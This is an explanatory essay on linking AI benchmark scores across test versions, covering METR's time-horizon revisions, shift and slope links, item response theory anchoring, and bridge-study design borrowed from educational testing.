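Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it ran some models on all four combinations to see how much each change mattered. These are the horizons for o3, in minutes:

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect cut o3's time horizon by 17 percent on the old tasks but raised it by 3 percent on the new ones. Without these two comparisons, METR would have seen only that the horizon rose from 94 to 119 minutes.

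Results also changed little for the other two models that METR ran on the new tasks with both kinds of software. GPT-4o went from 6 minutes to 5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 57. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes between versions.

METR compared five models on the old tasks, with less consistent results. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria, possibly because its scaffold suited them better. With the move to Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, though the confidence intervals are wide enough that Claude's change could be due to chance. METR didn't run the full comparison on the new tasks with any model newer than o3, so the evidence that the software hardly matters is weakest for the models with the longest horizons.

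### Linking with a shift or a slope

For an old model that nobody can re-run, a team can only estimate what the new score would have been. Linking means estimating a function that places scores from two versions of a test on one scale. In the simplest designs, the function comes from models that have taken both versions:

new = α + β · old + error

If β is 1, every score moves by the same amount, α. If β is anything else, the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between models. Take three models that have taken both versions and a fourth that its developer has retired:

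| | Old score | New score, constant shift | New score, slope of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Model C | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Retired model (estimated) | 40 | 35 | 25 |

In both cases, the average score of A, B and C falls by 5 points. Subtracting 5 from every old score would be right in the first case, but would place the retired model 10 points too high in the second.

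Zhang and colleagues needed a link for their study of AI capital because the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had repeatedly rescaled its composite index. They found the revisions by looking for sudden jumps in the same models' scores across archived copies of the website, and counted five between September 2025 and October 2026. They then fitted

log(index) = model's quality + effect of the date

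This adjustment is a constant shift on a logarithmic scale, so it assumes that each revision multiplied every model's index by the same factor. The result ranked models almost exactly as a more detailed method did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But a rank correlation can't show whether a revision stretched the distances between models.

METR's revision widened the ratios between models' time horizons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons of seven models and found a slope of 1.206, with a 95 percent interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's old horizon is twice another's, its new horizon is about 2.3 times as long (2^1.206). Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would leave the doubling time at 165 days, but this slope would shorten it to 165/1.206 = 137 days. The ends of the interval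 give 162 and 119 days.

The seven pairs in METR's January table give a steeper slope of about 1.26. The difference may be because Costa froze the data in August, after METR had removed a regularization penalty from its analysis. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, but random error in them tends to flatten the fitted line, so the true slope could be higher than 1.206.

Seven models are too few to measure a slope well. By Costa's calculation, a sample this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25 percent. To detect a 10 percent difference, a team would need scores on both versions from roughly 23 models, based on a link between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, or roughly 31, based on METR's link.

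Both figures assume that the models' old scores are spread out as they were in Costa's samples. The standard error of the slope is

SE(β) = s / √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² )

where the x_i are the old scores, x̄ is their average and s is the typical distance of a point from the line. Doubling the spread of the old scores helps as much as quadrupling the number of models. A team that can afford to re-run only eight models should therefore include very weak and very strong ones.

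The comparison can also depend on the scale used for scores. For six models tested on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, Costa found a slope of 1.31 using percentages and 0.98 using logits, where the logit of a score p is log(p/(1 − p)). Logits give more weight to changes near 0 or 100 percent. Going from 90 to 95 percent adds 0.75 logits, while going from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.20. So changing the benchmark appears to stretch the differences between models when scores are in percentages, but to shift all scores by about the same amount when they are in logits. Six models are too few to show which scale is right. The team should choose one in advance and check whether its conclusion also holds on the other.

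### Linking through individual items

Item response theory, the family of formulas used earlier to find wrong gold answers, links versions through their items. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is

P = σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is again the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its sharpness. The formula doesn't fix a zero point or a unit. Replace θ with Aθ + B, b with Ab + B, and a with a/A, and every probability stays the same. If a team fits the old and new versions separately, it therefore gets two scales that differ by an unknown A and B.

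We can find A and B using an anchor set, here a set of items that appear in both versions. Suppose two anchor items have difficulties of 0 and 1 on the old scale, and −1 and 1 on the new one. Converting from the new scale to the old one then requires A = 0.5 and B = 0.5. A model with an ability of 3 on the new scale has an ability of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2 on the old one.

Some anchor items will have become easier or harder over time, for example because their answers leaked. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test handles this. Duolingo fits a provisional link, removes the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and repeats this up to five times. The remaining anchors have to be stable only as a group. Duolingo also recalculates A and B for 200 plausible sets of item parameters, so that the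 link's uncertainty carries over into the final results. The test has hundreds of thousands of takers each quarter, far more than the number of AI models.

AI evaluators have one advantage over Duolingo, which is that a model can answer every item in a large bank and a person can't. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this by running the same models on every subset of a benchmark, so that the models serve as the anchors.

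Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, adapted another method from educational testing, fixed-parameter calibration, to benchmark suites that keep growing:

1. Fit the formula to the first dataset, using the answers of a group of reference models.
2. Sort the items into groups with similar parameters and keep the most typical item from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, estimate its items' parameters while holding the existing anchors' parameters fixed. Then choose anchors from the new dataset too.
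4. Give each new model only the anchors, estimate its ability from them, and predict its score on the full suite.

Fixing the anchors keeps the scale the same when the team adds a dataset to the suite. If the team re-estimated every item instead, the estimated abilities of older models would shift. Fixed anchors also mean that the team doesn't have to rerun older models outside the reference group. Habba and colleagues use a version of the formula that gives each model several abilities, since a model may be good at mathematics and poor at common sense.

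The method was tested with 395 models on six datasets and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points. The table shows how well the predicted rankings on the six datasets correlated with the rankings from the full datasets.

| Items per dataset | 25 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter calibration | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
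| Average over random items | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

An error of 2 to 3 points is acceptable for placing an old model on a long-term chart, but too large for choosing between two candidates that differ by 2 points. A plain average over 100 or more random items ranks the models nearly as well as the method does, which means much of the method's value is in putting scores on a common scale.

The method also needs many reference models. On the six datasets, predictions were unstable with 25 and became reliable only with about 100. Habba and colleagues simulated growth by adding the datasets in random order, but in practice later datasets are often harder and later models stronger. A real suite may therefore soon have to score models much stronger than the reference models.

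### Doubts about item response theory for AI

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the formulas can be fitted to AI benchmark results. Educational tests usually have many test takers with a smooth spread of ability, while AI benchmarks have far more items, fewer models, and often clusters of similar models. The study simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and tried four ways of fitting the formulas. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

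*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability scores. This happens when the items one model fails separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the items the other fails. A buyer who cares about the share of correct answers may reasonably prefer accuracy.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) links many benchmarks through models' average scores, because results for individual items are often unavailable. This also avoids fitting thousands of items, but splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight, even though the models' answers have not changed.

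A team with a dozen models should therefore prefer a backfill to any of these methods. If it has to link the old and new scores, it can fit a line through the models' total scores, which has only two parameters to estimate, and a plot shows how well it fits.

### How much evidence a change needs

Andrew Ho, an education researcher at Harvard and former member of NAEP's governing board, sorts bridge studies into three levels in *Measuring Change in a Changing World* (2022). The table lists these levels alongside comparable changes to AI tests.

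| Level | Who takes which version | What remains if the link fails | Comparable AI change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | New students take a new test that includes some old items | A rough trend from the old items | Replacing some items with others of the same kind |
| Silver | New students take both versions | An old trend that ends now and a new one that starts now | A new harness or a moderate revision of the tasks |
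| Gold | Students take both versions in the earlier year and again in the later one | Two trends that overlap | A new scaffold or a new type of task |

NAEP's 1988 bridge, which followed the reading anomaly, was a silver bridge by this definition. NAEP chose a gold bridge when it moved from paper to digital tests. Unlike a silver bridge, a gold bridge can show whether the effect of the change differs between years.

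A gold bridge with schoolchildren requires planning years ahead, but an AI team can often run one in a week by giving both versions to an older generation of models and a newer one. METR's results show why the older generation matters. The horizons of all five 2025 models in the table above rose, by 7 to 55 percent. A silver bridge with only those five would have suggested that the new suite raises every horizon, and METR would have missed the decreases for GPT-4.

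Ho recommends staggering major changes, with a separate bridge for each. When a team can't wait, it can cross the changes, as METR did with tasks and software. Some improvements in method may need only a bronze bridge if theory and simulations show that the old and new methods are equivalent. For AI tests, a change to the scorer often needs even less, because the team can rescore all the saved outputs and measure the effect on every model directly.

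Ho also doubts that a test should stay linked to its first year forever. He prefers a moving window, in which each version shares items with recent versions and comparisons are reliable over four to eight years. The test can then change along with what students learn. But errors build up with each link between versions. If each link has an independent error of 1 point, a comparison across nine links has an error of 3 points. AI tests change every few months, so nine links might cover only two or three years.

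### Publishing both series

METR updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with new results and offers both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, so a reader who wrote down a horizon in 2025 can still find the series it came from. The page also links to the raw data and has a dated list of changes, including new models and corrections.

The overlap is the most useful part of such a chart because it lets readers see whether the new version changed every model's score by the same amount. The team should show both scores for every model that has them. Ho warns against a common alternative, which is to show only a step between the old line and the new one. The step implies that adding a constant would join the lines, which is wrong whenever the slope has changed.

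Scores estimated with a link need a different symbol from measured scores, and a wider interval that includes the link's error. METR's stitched trend does the first of these by colouring the three reused estimates differently.

### When to start a new series

Sometimes no link between the old and new scores is defensible, and the old series should end. The clearest case is when the old models are no longer available and the two versions of the protocol share no items, so nothing connects their scales. If the versions do share items, these can still support a rough link, provided the team kept the old models' answers to them.

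A change in what the test measures also calls for a new series, even when many models have been scored on both versions. MMLU-Pro has more answer options than MMLU, and its questions require more reasoning. Strong models may do well on both, so a line may fit the two sets of scores closely. But a future model could improve on one test and not the other, and using that line to convert its score would then give a wrong result with no sign of the error.

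METR faced this kind of change again in November 2026, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer coding tasks can extend the existing scale if enough models are tested on both suites. Tasks that test judgment are better reported separately, because a single horizon for both kinds would change with the mix of tasks.

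Linking also fails when the old test can no longer measure the models needed to link the versions. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. A model with an estimated horizon of 30 hours is therefore a poor anchor for a harder suite, and weaker models don't show how the two scales relate in that range. Contamination can also bias the link. If the anchor models saw the old items in training but not the new ones, the link will overstate the new test's difficulty relative to the old one, and will convert an uncontaminated model's old score to a new score that is too low.

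A bridge study can show that old scores can't be converted to new ones. This is the case if the new version ranks the models very differently and repeat runs confirm the difference, just as with a judge that changes the order of outputs.

Ho suggests that evaluators could still report progress when a link fails by combining gains from successive test versions using published weights. The US Consumer Price Index similarly tracks average prices even though the goods in its basket change. This method works for describing a trend but not for a release threshold, because a threshold of 95 percent refers to a particular set of tasks, and an index doesn't show which tasks a model can do.

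A team that starts a new series should give it a new name or version number and reset any thresholds. It should also run every available older model on the new version at launch, so the series begins with some history. It should start with hosted models that have a retirement date, even if the new protocol is still a draft. If the draft changes later, the team can at least rescore the saved outputs.

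To avoid another break, the team can choose a few permanent anchors from models with downloadable weights. Costa lists repeated testing of a panel of such models among the requirements for tracking progress. The team needs to add stronger models to the panel as models improve, because an anchor that fails every task on a harder version can't help link that version to the next.
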